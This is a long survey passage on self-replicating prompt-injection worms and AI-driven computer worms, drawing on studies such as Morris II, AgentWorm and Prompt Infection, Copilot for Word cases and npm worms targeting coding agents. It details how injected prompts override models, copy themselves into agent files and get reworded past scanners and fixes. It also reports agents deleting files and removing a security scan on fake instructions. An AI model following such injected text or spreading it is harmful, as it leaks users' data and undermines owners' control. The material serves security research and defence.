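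The other difference is that nobody could delete Code Red or Slammer from every infected machine at once. A single missed copy can start a worm spreading again. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm, controlled by AI agents, that moved between machines in an isolated network of 33. In one run the researchers accidentally included a file of administrator passwords with the worm's code, and the copies shared the passwords and spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers shut down all the copies except one they had missed, which still had the passwords and started a second wave.

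npm can remove every poisoned version from its registry, which cuts T for all of them at once. It has no such control over copies elsewhere. After the main November outbreak, Wiz saw 100 to 200 new repositories of stolen data every day for a month. About 5 percent of these later infections came from companies' private registries and caches that still held poisoned packages. More than 90 percent came from AsyncAPI's extension for code editors, although Wiz had at first seen no active spread through OpenVSX.

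OpenVSX removed the malicious extension on 26 November, but that left an older version as the newest available, so editors with the malicious version didn't replace it. On 24 December, AsyncAPI released a clean version with a higher number. Editors updated automatically, and within five days only a handful of new repositories appeared each day. The steady rate before that is what we would expect if R was below 1 but a source of new infections remained. Some of the repositories may also have come from the same machines infecting themselves repeatedly.

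A registry worm could also make T longer by avoiding attention. Bruant (2016), in *Defeating the npm worm*, accepted that npm would catch a fast worm by monitoring publishing rates, but asked about a "patient" one that published no more often than the maintainer normally did. It could, for example, add itself to the maintainer's next release. Such a worm would spread much more slowly than ChainDrop, but its R could be far higher if its versions stayed up for weeks instead of hours.

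## Prompts that copy themselves between AI assistants

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) presented Morris II, the first demonstration of a worm made of text, in *Here Comes The AI Worm*. They designed it to spread between email assistants, programs that use a language model to draft messages. It waits in a mailbox for the owner's next email, much as the npm worm that Bruant imagined would wait for a maintainer's next release. They revised the paper in January 2025 and again for a security conference later that year, where they renamed the worm RAGworm, so its published figures depend on the version.

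### How an email becomes a carrier

An email assistant writes better replies if it can consult earlier correspondence, but a whole mailbox is usually too much text to give a model at once. Many assistants therefore use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The assistant stores each email with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the text is about. When the user asks for a draft, the assistant finds the stored emails whose embeddings are most similar to the new message's and gives those emails to the model.

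Morris II spreads entirely through an email assistant's routine work of storing messages, retrieving them, and drafting replies. The attacker sends one email containing the prompt, and the assistant stores it. The prompt has no effect until the user asks for help with another message and the assistant retrieves the infected email. The model then follows the prompt and writes a draft that contains both a normal reply and a copy of the prompt. Once the draft goes out, the recipient's assistant stores it, and the prompt can spread from that mailbox in the same way.

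The prompt has three working parts. The first is an override, or jailbreak, which tells the model to drop its usual role and adopt a new one. The second tells the model to repeat the whole prompt in its answer. The third is the payload, which in the main tests told the model to list private information from the other emails it had been given. Cohen and colleagues call these parts j, r and m, and define a self-replicating prompt by what survives a chain of models:

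pre₁ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ p₁ ‖ suf₁ → … → preₙ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ pₙ ‖ sufₙ

The ‖ sign joins pieces of text. The ordinary text before and after the prompt (pre and suf) and the payload's output (p) can change at every hop, but the three instructions must be copied intact.

The email program, not the prompt, sets the address, so the private information goes to whoever the user writes to next and never returns to the attacker. Cohen and colleagues say such an attack would be meant to embarrass people. They also tried payloads that added a phishing link or an advertisement, which would be more useful to a criminal.

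The first version of the worm worked with GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, and one variant hid the prompt in an image. Schneier (2024), in *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*, quotes the researchers as saying that the image made the assistant forward the message to other people.

### What the Enron tests measured

The January 2025 revision tested each step on real emails from Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. The researchers chose 20 employees at random, built a mailbox for each from 50 received and 50 sent emails, and added the worm. Their assistant, which used Google's 2024 model Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote new emails from a subject line, expanded short drafts and answered incoming messages, 1,000 times each.

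A run succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the worm, the model copied the prompt exactly, and the draft leaked at least one private item. When the assistant retrieved 20 emails at a time, the worm succeeded in about 20 percent of replies and expanded drafts. It succeeded less often when the assistant had only a subject line to work from, because the worm's opening was about Enron and the subject lines didn't mention the company. The paper concludes that the worm would reach a new mailbox about once every five emails.

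That figure depends heavily on the small mailboxes. An assistant that chose 20 emails at random from a mailbox of 100 would have found the worm 20 percent of the time, which is about as often. In a mailbox of 10,000, it would have found the worm once in 500 tries.

The retrieval tests support the same conclusion. The researchers tried five harmless openings for the infected email. When the assistant retrieved 70 percent of the mailbox, it found the worm 77.1 percent of the time if the email began with Wikipedia's introduction to Enron, barely above the 70 percent expected by chance, and only 19.5 percent of the time if it began with a note of congratulations. The researchers also compared embedding programs, with the assistant retrieving 60 percent of the mailbox. Google's program found the worm 57.1 percent of the time and the smallest program found it 19.9 percent of the time, both worse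 than chance.

An attacker could improve on this by writing about something the victim often discusses. Later copies might also spread better than the original, because each one follows a genuine reply and an assistant may retrieve it when the same people return to the subject. But an opening that suits one company's email will probably spread less well outside that company.

Copying was much more reliable than retrieval. The researchers passed the worm along a chain of all 20 employees in random order, and repeated this 50 times. They put the worm in the model's context at every hop, so it didn't have to be retrieved. Until the 11th hop, the model both copied the worm and carried out its payload more than 90 percent of the time. By the 20th, the rate was between 40 and 80 percent, depending on how many other emails the model had to read. These figures somewhat understate the worm's success,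 because a copy with one changed word counted as a failure even if it would still have worked.

How well the worm copied itself also depended on the model. With ten emails as context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied it almost perfectly through all 20 hops, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 64 percent by the last. Each chain used a single model, but a real worm would have to pass between assistants running different models. All the models tested date from 2024, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

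The payload was the least accurate part. In a version that collected only email addresses, Gemini 1.5 Flash invented 26 percent of the addresses it listed when given ten emails and 37 percent when given 100.

The R from the model of registry worms (the average number of new victims per victim) also applies to self-copying prompts. If one in five attempts succeeds, an infected user who sends more than five assisted emails to new people will infect more than one of them on average, provided they all have a vulnerable assistant. There is no central registry from which someone could delete every copy, though a large email provider could search the mailboxes it hosts.

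In the conference version, Cohen and colleagues report faster spread, with each infected assistant reaching 20 others within one to three days, depending on how much email its user sends. At the earlier rate, reaching 20 assistants would take 100 emails, or 33 to 100 a day. Few people write that many, so either the newer worm succeeds more often or the figure applies to very busy users.

### A detector that looks for repetition

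A self-replicating prompt has to appear in both the model's input and its output, and the researchers used this to build a detector called the Virtual Donkey. It compares each draft with the emails the model read, using three standard measures of overlapping text. A small classifier then uses the highest scores to flag likely worms. The detector warns the user about a flagged draft, and the user decides whether to send it. The check takes little computation because it doesn't need a second call to a language model.

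On Enron emails with the original worm, the detector caught every infected draft and falsely flagged 1.5 percent of clean ones. The researchers' claim that it is also robust on unfamiliar data is only partly true. The table shows the results at the detector's default setting, then the false alarms when the researchers made it strict enough to catch every worm.

| Test data | Worms caught, default setting | False alarms, default setting | False alarms when catching every worm |
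|---|---|---|---|
| Original worm, Enron emails | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Payload that imitates a cowboy | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Phishing payload | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| Advertising payload | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| Unfamiliar jailbreaks | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| Hillary Clinton's emails | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

At its default setting, the detector works well on new payloads and jailbreaks. It does worse on a different person's emails, where it missed about one worm in 16 and flagged one clean draft in eight. It could be set to catch every worm in any of the data sets, but on four of them it then flagged about half or more of the clean drafts, and a user would soon ignore those warnings.

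The detector can miss a few worms without much harm if R stays below 1, but the researchers didn't test it against attackers who know how it works. One might tell the model to reword the prompt at each hop, although that would also make copying errors more likely. Cohen and colleagues report that DonkeyRail, the detector in the conference version, has a similar false-alarm rate of 1.7 percent and adds less than 40 milliseconds to each draft.

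### Infection inside a team of agents

Morris II needs people to exchange emails, but in a multi-agent system, several language models divide up a task and write to each other directly. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested whether one infected document could take over such a system. Only the first agent read outside text, which was a web page, PDF or email. The others planned, summarized, edited and wrote.

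Their prompt has the same three parts as Morris II and adds a data field that each infected agent can fill in. In the data theft test, the agent that read the document passed the prompt to one with access to a database. The second agent added private records to the data field, and a third wrote a program that sent them to the attacker. Morris II could not get stolen data back to the attacker. In other tests, the last agent left the prompt out of its answer, so the user saw only a scam or a malicious link.

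The researchers compared this prompt with an ordinary injection that the first agent could pass on only once. When every agent could read the whole conversation, the self-replicating prompt did better in most scam, malware and misinformation attacks, succeeding 14 percent more often with GPT-4o and about three times as often with GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the ordinary injection did slightly better at data theft in larger teams, probably because copying the prompt added to the work each agent already had to do.

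The self-replicating prompt succeeded about 20 percent less often when agents saw only part of the conversation, but the ordinary injection rarely got past the second agent. So copying matters most when the agents have no shared record containing the original text.

GPT-4o was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5, despite being more capable. When attacks on GPT-4o failed, it had usually ignored the prompt (66 percent of failures, against 9 percent for GPT-3.5), while GPT-3.5 tended to garble the copy or do nothing useful. The paper describes these percentages as shares of all attacks, but they fit its other results better as shares of failures. A model that follows instructions more precisely also makes more accurate copies of a worm. Newer models are therefore safer only if their ability to ignore injected text has improved faster than their ability to carry it out.

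#### A simulated town

Lee and Tiwari also built a simulated town in which 10 to 50 agents, all running on GPT-4o, talked in random pairs. They infected one agent at the start by replacing its instructions. The prompt reached every agent in a 10-agent town in 4.7 turns on average, and in a 20-agent town in 6.3. If each agent meets one partner per turn, the number of infected agents can at most double each turn, so even a prompt that spread in every conversation would need four turns to reach 10 agents and five to reach 20. The prompt must therefore have spread in almost every conversation between an infected agent and an uninfected one.

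This depended on the prompt raising its own importance rating in the agents' memory. Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, chosen by recency, relevance and importance, and a language model rated the importance. GPT-4o gave the infectious prompt an average of 1.9 out of 10, but gave it 10 every time when the prompt also asked for a top rating. Without that request, the infection died out after about three turns as other memories displaced it. Retrieval was the weak step in the spread, as it was for Morris II, but here the prompt could influence it.

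Lee and Tiwari tried to defend against these attacks by labeling each message with the name of the agent that wrote it, but the label alone reduced successful attacks by only 5 percent. They also tried inserting a special symbol to separate agents' text from the user's. This stopped every attack until they adapted their prompt, after which 76 percent succeeded. Combining the label and the symbol again stopped every attack, but that result deserves caution because the symbol alone had failed so quickly. The researchers wrote all their attacks by hand, and they note that automatically generated ones can get past defenses of this kind.

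### From test assistants to commercial products

The main objection to the 2024 work is that the researchers built the assistants they attacked. IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* notes that they had not tested Morris II on a publicly available email assistant. Their test assistants could also reply automatically, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Self-Propagating Worm Created to Target Generative AI Systems*. A person reviewing replies before they were sent might notice strange instructions and a list of colleagues' phone numbers at the end of a short message.

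Cohen and colleagues call the worm "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open a link or an attachment. In the revised paper, however, the user still asks for a draft and sends it, and they concede that the copied text is visible. An attacker could hide the prompt with invisible characters, but the leaked information would still show.

They answer that commercial assistants offer the same functions. Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini for Workspace both write new emails, expand drafts and suggest replies. The material published with the conference version also includes a demonstration of the whole attack on Gemini Workspace. That answers the complaint that no real product was involved, but one demonstration is little evidence of how often the attack would work or how many users would send the draft without reading it.

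Other work has confirmed that assistants in commercial use follow injected instructions. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, 2025) rated 73 percent of the threats it analyzed as high or critical risks to users. It also found that defenses could reduce the risk to medium or lower, and Google has since added some.

The best evidence of a prompt copying itself in a commercial product comes from Microsoft Word. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, 2026) describes a prompt that spreads through Copilot, the AI assistant in Word. The attacker hides instructions in a document as small white text. *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* (The Next Web) explains that Word removes color and font size before passing the document to the model, so Copilot reads the hidden text as easily as the rest. If someone uses the document as source material for a new one, Copilot may change figures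 in the new document and copy the hidden instructions into it. The new document can then infect others, even if the original no longer exists.

This attack largely avoids the objection about visible text. The user is unlikely to see the white text, and a wrong number in a report is much harder to notice than a list of phone numbers in an email.

Måløy told Microsoft about the problem on 6 March 2026 and published 144 days later. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports that an update in early April stopped his original wording, but a reworded prompt got through. Willison (2026) notes that no fix so far covers the whole class of attack. The prompt spreads only when a person chooses an infected document as a source for Copilot. Gridinsoft's *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* (2026) says that opening or sharing the file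 wasn't shown to be enough to spread the prompt, and that there is no public evidence of attacks on real organizations.

### Self-replicating prompts on newer models

*Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) repeated the email attack from *Here Comes The AI Worm* using Falcon3, an open model released in December 2024, and found that it still worked. But Falcon3 is only a few months newer than some of the models in the original tests.

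OpenAI has a model called GPT-Red that is trained to attack other models by finding new prompt injections. In June 2026, while using it to make GPT-5.6 more resistant, OpenAI found injections that made the target model repeat them where others would read them. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that OpenAI disclosed the finding on 25 September and had seen no effects outside simulated tools.

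CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) describes several self-copying prompts. In the simplest example, a user asks an assistant to answer an email about a training session. The email contains a hidden request to reply in Spanish and quote the whole email at the end, supposedly to help a scheduling system. GPT-5.4-mini did both, and the quoted email carried the request to the next reader. A more elaborate attack on GPT-5.5, in the workplace chat service Slack, led the model through a series of messages that seemed relevant, drew it away from the user's task and got it to forward the injected message. In a third case, the prompt copied itself into a file.

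The Spanish email asks for two things that a sender might reasonably want, without role-play or a dramatic attempt to override the model's instructions. The model has no obvious reason to refuse. A detector like the Virtual Donkey would also have trouble with it, because people often quote emails in their replies.

These examples came from a system that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses, so they show that newer models can spread a prompt but not how often this would happen. OpenAI now uses such attacks in training and expects its future models to resist them better. CBINEWS suggests that the training could backfire and teach models to pass on prompts less noticeably, but offers no evidence that this has happened.

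### When enough people have an assistant

Self-replicating prompts are still rare. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of 36 incidents and demonstrations involving malicious prompts, counts three worms. Miessler argues in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* that this could change quickly. In his scenario, attackers have spent months collecting email addresses and other ways to reach AI systems, and are waiting until most people have an assistant that reads their messages. He expects that to happen in late 2026 or early 2027.

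He has no evidence that anyone is waiting, but the arithmetic supports part of his argument. Suppose an infected user sends 50 assisted emails to different people and the worm succeeds in one out of five. If every recipient has a vulnerable assistant, R is 10. If only a tenth do, R is 1, and the worm is close to dying out. A prompt that doesn't spread today could therefore spread widely later, without any improvement, because more people use assistants. Better resistance to injection would lower R.

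A worm can also keep spreading between two kinds of assistant when neither kind could sustain it alone. Suppose each infected email or document assistant infects an average of 0.5 others of its own kind and 0.6 of the other kind. R is then 1.1 across both kinds together. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives a similar example with two classes of agent and invented inputs. The combined growth factor is 1.092, and it falls to 0.381 if defenders isolate the agents from outside systems and limit what they store.

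## Worm demonstrations on agents that keep files and run tools

Morris II often failed because the email assistant never retrieved the infected message. An agent that keeps its own instruction files removes that obstacle because it loads those files, including any text that has gotten into them, at the start of every session.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, works this way. It had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. It exchanges messages through services such as Telegram and Discord, and it can browse the web, edit files and run shell commands, which let it do almost anything its user can do on the computer. A file called SOUL.md describes the agent's personality, and AGENTS.md holds its working rules. OpenClaw doesn't check who last changed these files before adding them to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before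 any conversation. The agent can edit the files itself. Owners can also install skills, packages that add abilities, from a public marketplace called ClawHub.

Many of these agents also keep notes from earlier sessions and run on a schedule to check for work. A saved instruction can therefore take effect when nobody is using the agent.

### From a chat message to a standing instruction

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a worm for OpenClaw and tested it against the unmodified program on a private network. An infected agent sends another agent text in a shared chat, presented as a routine setup step. If the second agent complies, it writes the worm into AGENTS.md in two places. One entry is added to the list of startup tasks, so the payload runs after every restart. The other is a general rule for conversations that makes the agent send the worm along with its ordinary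 replies.

In one recorded run, an infected agent welcomed a newcomer to a group chat and gave it setup steps. The newcomer changed its own AGENTS.md within 25 seconds. When another agent joined the chat about a minute later, the newly infected agent sent it the same steps, with no further message from the attacker.

The researchers compared three routes. In the web route, the infected agent shares a link to a page containing the text. In the skill route, it recommends a malicious skill whose setup instructions add the text to AGENTS.md. In the direct route, it sends the text itself. They combined each route with three payloads: one collected information about the machine, one wasted computing power, and one fetched new instructions from the attacker's web address.

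They ran every combination 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials. In each trial, the infected agent had up to three attempts of up to eight conversation turns each. A trial succeeded if the victim saved the worm, ran the payload after a restart and then included the worm in its reply to a routine message. The table shows the percentage of trials that succeeded.

| Model | Web route | Skill route | Direct route | All trials |
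|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66 | 91 | 96 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73 | 89 | 71 | 78 |
| GLM-5 | 39 | 90 | 39 | 56 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42 | 87 | 39 | 56 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37 | 53 | 31 | 40 |
| All models | 51 | 82 | 55 | 63 |

The skill route worked best on every model except Minimax-M2.5. Installing a skill normally means following its setup instructions, so a change to AGENTS.md probably looks less odd as part of that setup than in a message from a stranger. But the researchers list pre-installed skills among the scripted parts of the test, so the 82 percent may reflect how readily agents follow a skill's instructions more than whether they would install one that a stranger recommended.

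Retrying raised the worm's average success rate across the five models from 46 percent on the first attempt to 63 percent. On GLM-5, the direct route succeeded 62 percent of the time with the payload that collected information and 16 percent with the one that fetched orders. Zhang and colleagues' own results therefore don't support their conclusion that success did not depend on the payload.

Refusing the payload did not always stop the worm from spreading. Kimi-K2.5 saved the worm in 65 percent of trials but ran the payload in only 48 percent, because it often rejected the command after the restart. It still passed the worm on in 55 percent. An owner who watched only for suspicious commands would miss some infected agents. In 90 further trials with five restarts each, no agent removed the worm's text from its file.

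The worm also worked on Hermes Agent, a separate program with a similar design. Hermes's scanner, which checks new skills for dangerous commands, blocked the original payloads every time. After the researchers reworded them, all of the payloads passed the scanner. The worm then succeeded in 57 percent of trials, compared with 91 percent for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model.

### Why copies fade over several hops

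The 2,250 trials ended once the infected agent had put the worm in a reply, whether or not the worm then infected another agent. Zhang and colleagues measured chains of infection separately, running 30 chains for each route with a limit of five hops. The chains averaged 4.8 hops by the skill route, 4.1 by the web route and 3.0 by the direct route. They apparently ran on Minimax-M2.5, the paper's default model and the one that complied most often, so chains would probably be shorter on other models.

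The direct route weakened over successive hops because each agent had to write the message again. To prevent errors, the infected agent asks its victim to paste back the changed file and compares it word for word with the original, but the message still changed from hop to hop. An order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a peer, and the instructions for changing the file became vaguer, so the next agent was less likely to comply. Each hop succeeded 74 percent of the time on average. At a constant rate, five hops in a row would succeed 22 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the skill route, where each hop succeeded 96 percent of the time.

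The web and skill routes avoid this decay because agents pass on only a link or the name of a skill, and every victim reads the same original. Defenders therefore also have a single page or package to remove, as on a software registry. Agents already infected would keep the text in their files, but they would be recommending a page or skill that no longer exists.

An attacker may be able to reduce the decay. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) used three language models to develop more durable wording. One proposed a text, the second summarized and paraphrased it as a busy agent might, and the third judged whether the result would still spread. Zha and Wang report that the improved texts kept more of their effect than ordinary ones, but they published no figures while the affected developers worked on fixes.

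Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, also had trouble getting ideas to spread past one hop. They put six agents to work on a shared coding project and gave one of them an idea to spread, such as a love of whales or the belief that AI should dominate humans. They counted an agent as infected only if it clearly argued for the idea in its own memory file. Harmless ideas spread on most models when the first agent could message everyone. When it could message only one other agent, which then had to persuade the rest, few ideas spread. The comparison is a little unfair, because an automated process had developed the wording in the first setting, where no agent needed to relay it.

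The idea of AI dominance spread on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash but not on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. The AgentWorm trials included no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so their 63 percent figure may not apply to agents running on those companies' models.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless project an outbreak among all 40,000 OpenClaw agents. They assume that each infected agent meets five others per round. It would infect 4.2 of them at Minimax-M2.5's success rate of 84 percent, and two at Kimi-K2.5's 40 percent. If owners clean up 5 percent of infections each round, the infected share settles at 95 to 97 percent. If they clean up half, it settles at 37 to 58 percent.

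The projection depends mostly on the figure of five contacts per round, which is a guess. With one contact per round and half the infections cleaned up, the projected worm dies out. The projection also treats the agents as one evenly mixed population, but many personal agents probably exchange messages mostly with their owners.

### The sandbox that nobody had turned on

Zhang and colleagues tested two kinds of built-in security settings that an OpenClaw owner can turn on. Restricting shell commands stopped the payload every time. But agents still saved the worm in 75 percent of trials and passed it on in 70 percent, almost as often as without the restriction, because OpenClaw edits files through a separate tool.

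The other setting, a sandbox, runs all the agent's tools in a temporary container, cut off from the computer's real files. The agent could still try to change AGENTS.md, but any change disappeared with the container. The worm failed in every trial, on every model and by every route. This result doesn't depend on the model refusing anything, so better wording wouldn't help the worm, though a flaw in the sandbox would. The sandbox presumably also discards useful changes an agent makes to its own instructions.

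The researchers then collected 104 OpenClaw configuration files that people had published on GitHub and could read 82 of them. None turned on the sandbox, and three restricted commands. Fifty-one required a login to reach the agent, which doesn't help against a worm that arrives in a conversation the agent has already joined. Only 50 of the files came from people's backups or active installations, and people who publish their settings may not be typical. Still, chance is unlikely to explain why none of those 50 turned on the sandbox. According to Matsuoka, a likely reason is that OpenClaw's documentation describes the sandbox as off by default.

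Written warnings were less reliable than the sandbox. Without a warning, the worm succeeded 65 percent of the time on the four models in this test. General advice to be careful lowered that to 55 percent, and telling the agent to treat outside text as data lowered it to 53 percent. An explicit rule against changing its own files on a stranger's instructions lowered it to 37 percent. When the rule failed, it was usually because the agent read the rule and the worm in the same file and followed the worm's more concrete steps.

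Papadopoulos and colleagues, by contrast, found that a brief warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune. The results may differ because a warned agent can recognize an attempt to convert it to a cause, while AgentWorm looks like ordinary setup work.

### Write, reread, act

AGENTS.md is one of many places where injected text can survive. Zha and Wang wrote a program that reads an agent's source code and traces which saved files end up in the model's prompt. It found 31 such places in three open-source agent frameworks (11, 12 and 8), whose names they withhold. These places include memory files, identity files and lists of scheduled tasks.

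Five of the 31 feed into the system prompt, and the other 26 into the part of the prompt that normally holds the user's requests. Agents obeyed injected text more often when it appeared among the user's requests. Zha and Wang suggest this is because models treat text there as a direct command and because it comes just before the model's answer. They describe the rates only as "high" and "lower," so the size of the difference is unknown.

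The worm targets the list that an agent checks on a schedule. The agent reads the attacker's message in a chat and saves some version of it to the list. At the next scheduled check, the text enters the prompt and makes the agent post it in a shared channel, where other agents read it. No human action is needed after the first message. The worm infected chains of three agents within each framework, and a chain of three that crossed from one framework to another without any change to the text. In a related test, an agent that could only edit files and send messages infected one that could run commands.

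These tests show that such chains are possible but not how often they succeed. The results are mostly check marks, with no number of trials. The only two models tested were GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old, and both obeyed the worm 100 percent of the time. Cross describes simulations in which OpenAI used research versions of a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. One deleted a folder of reports after reading a fake system warning and then copied the attack into a file. Another removed a security scan from a build script because of a fake note about compaction, the process of summarizing a long conversation to save space.

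Zha and Wang reduce the attack to three events in order:

W(f) → R(f) → A

W(f) means the agent writes text influenced by the attacker to a file f. R(f) means the contents of f later enter the model's prompt, and A is a high-risk action that follows, such as sending a message or running a command. Weeks may pass between the steps, which makes the connection hard to detect with a filter that checks one message at a time.

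Ordinary permissions can't distinguish this pattern from normal use either, because an agent has good reasons to do each of these things. When the researchers turned off messaging, the infection persisted but couldn't spread. When they turned off file writing, it could spread but not persist. Turning off both stopped the infection but also kept the agent from doing its normal work.

#### What the no-propagation theorem proves

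In Zha and Wang's defence, the software that runs the agent breaks the sequence, so the model doesn't have to recognize an attack. The software labels text from outside as tainted, along with anything the agent writes after reading it, and keeps tainted files out of the prompt while the agent can take high-risk actions. An agent that has to read something from outside, such as an email, can summarize or analyze it but loses its high-risk actions until something other than the model restores them. The software also locks the core instruction files and accepts notes into trusted memory only in a fixed format that leaves no room for free-form instructions.

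The theorem states that under these rules, no attacker's text can complete the sequence of write, reread and act, through any number of files or agents. The proof covers two cases:

- If the text comes back through a file, the agent must have written it there earlier. The file therefore carries the label, and the software blocks the read.
- If the text arrives for the first time from outside, there was no earlier write to label. But reading it removes the agent's high-risk actions, so the software blocks the last step.

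The proof assumes that the software controls every such read and every high-risk action. It also assumes that labels start out correct, that they survive restarts and file renames, and that the model can never clear a label itself.

Given those assumptions, the conclusion follows almost directly from the rules. It is harder to establish whether a real agent can meet the assumptions. An agent with an ordinary shell can start a program that reads and writes files outside the software's control, and Zha and Wang accept that such systems need the operating system or a container to provide extra protection. Their rules also let a person approve a blocked action, and the theorem can't guarantee that the person will notice the worm.

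The defence could also interfere with useful work. A coding agent that reads a stranger's bug report would lose the ability to run commands, which it needs to fix the bug. Zha and Wang report that the defence blocked all their attacks without disrupting legitimate tasks, but they tested it on only one of the three frameworks and published no measurements of delay or lost work.

### A worm whose model writes the attacks

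The worms described so far attack language models. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes a worm that breaks into ordinary computers, using a language model to work out how to attack each one. Older worms such as WannaCry, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, carried a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they used would stop them.

In 15 separate runs of seven days each, the researchers released the worm from a single machine on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows servers and simulated smart devices. On average, the worm identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines (70 percent of the network) and started a copy of itself on 20.4 (62 percent). The paper gives the share of the network controlled as 73.8 percent, but that figure is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities. The copies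 reached 5.1 generations on average, and seven in two runs.

The model, released in 2025, is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it, and it fits on one high-end graphics processor (GPU). A surrounding program breaks each attack into stages and prompts the model to plan, check the plan against earlier failures, act, and record what it learned. The model devised the attacks itself, but it made too many errors when it tried to install the worm on a new machine, so the researchers wrote tools for that step. With the tools, the worm copied itself to 88 percent of the machines it controlled.

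The worm gained control in 44 percent of attempts, and most failures came from badly formed attack code. Multiplying that by the 88 percent success rate for copying gives about 39 percent for a whole attack, close to the roughly 37 percent that the newsletter Import AI (2026) calculates. The worm made up for failed attacks because copies on other machines tried the same targets again.

The worm could also use flaws that became public after the model's training ended. On three machines with vulnerabilities disclosed in April and May 2026, it gained control in 41 of 67 attempts, using published information the researchers had made available. A company that takes weeks to install security updates would be exposed to a worm like this.

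The worm is designed to run its model on the GPUs of captured machines, with copies on weaker machines sending their queries to those GPUs. The attacker then pays nothing for each new victim, and no AI company can cut the worm off. But in the 15 main runs, the model ran on a shared pool of the researchers' own GPUs. The researchers tested GPU takeover separately, and it worked in 22 of 32 attempts. They acknowledge that the shared pool may have made the worm look faster than it would be in practice. Even with the pool, the worm took a week to reach about 20 machines.

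### What closed test networks leave open

The researchers planted at least one vulnerability in every machine on the test network, and none of the machines ran antivirus or intrusion detection software. The runs therefore can't show how long the worm would take to find a few weak machines among many secure ones, or how soon a security team would notice it. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, made a similar criticism of separate self-replication tests by Palisade Research. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, he compares many such environments to "soft jelly" and expects less alarming results on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

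Some of the limits make the worm look less dangerous than it could be. The researchers deliberately gave it no means of hiding, and they used a fairly small model that was already behind the best available. Better models should write fewer broken attacks.

This worm's model fits in 80 gigabytes of GPU memory and needs to run on only some of the infected machines, which weakens the common objection that language models are too big to spread unnoticed. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would look suspicious. Small devices might also pool their resources. *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a report from Anthropic in which a program divided itself among 15 Android TV boxes and used a little computing power from each. Anthropic thinks AI-driven worms are "months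 away."

The AgentWorm tests were artificial in a different way. All the agents ran on one computer and exchanged messages through a relay instead of a real chat service. They had no other conversation to distract them, and no person was present to question an agent that told the others to edit their files. Zhang and colleagues expect a real worm to spread more slowly and to succeed less often at each hop.

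Nobody has publicly documented a self-replicating prompt spreading among real users' systems. AgentWorm and the worm built by Zha and Wang ran only in the researchers' test systems. Cross notes that OpenAI's published examples show one agent copying an injection, but don't show a second agent being infected. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public case of the complete attack he models. But that attack also requires a hidden instruction that lies dormant and then causes large-scale destruction, so his finding doesn't rule out a simpler worm. The closest real cases are npm worms that plant instructions for coding agents, although ordinary code copies those worms. A prompt that spread quietly could be hard to detect, because private chats and agents' memory files leave no public record like npm's list of releases.

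## How npm worms use coding agents on infected machines

Since February 2026, several npm worms have used the coding agents on infected machines. They steal the agents' saved logins, plant commands that run when an agent starts, prompt the agent to collect secrets, or disguise their own work as an agent's. Only some of these methods depend on a language model's judgement, though reports often treat them all as one kind of attack on AI. Training a model to refuse suspicious requests can't stop an agent program from running a command in its settings file before the model has read anything.

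### Stolen agent logins

ChainDrop searches about 140 places on an infected machine for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Likhith lists 11 files among them that belong to AI tools, including Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent), OpenAI's Codex, Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent) and OpenClaw. The worm in SAP's packages had already taken Claude's configuration files in April, according to Unit 42, although Likhith calls this kind of theft new. SANDWORM_MODE, the February worm, collected keys for nine companies' models and, as SecurityWeek reports, checked whether the keys worked.

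The worm copies agents' login and settings files just as it copies npm tokens, without using a model. A thief with an agent login can use the victim's account and run up the bill, and the settings may also hold keys for other services the agent connects to. But a Claude or Codex login doesn't let anyone publish on npm, so this theft adds more to the damage than to the spread. None of these reports traces an infected package to a stolen agent login.

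### Start-up hooks that run without an npm install

A start-up hook is a command that a program runs automatically when a session begins. Developers use hooks for tasks such as checking that they have the right tool versions. A hook's settings can be stored in a project's repository, so anyone who can change the repository can add a hook.

On 3 June 2026, the Miasma worm did this to mantine-datatable, a component for showing tables on web pages. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes a commit titled as a dependency update. It actually added a 4.3-megabyte file containing the worm, and five ways to start it.

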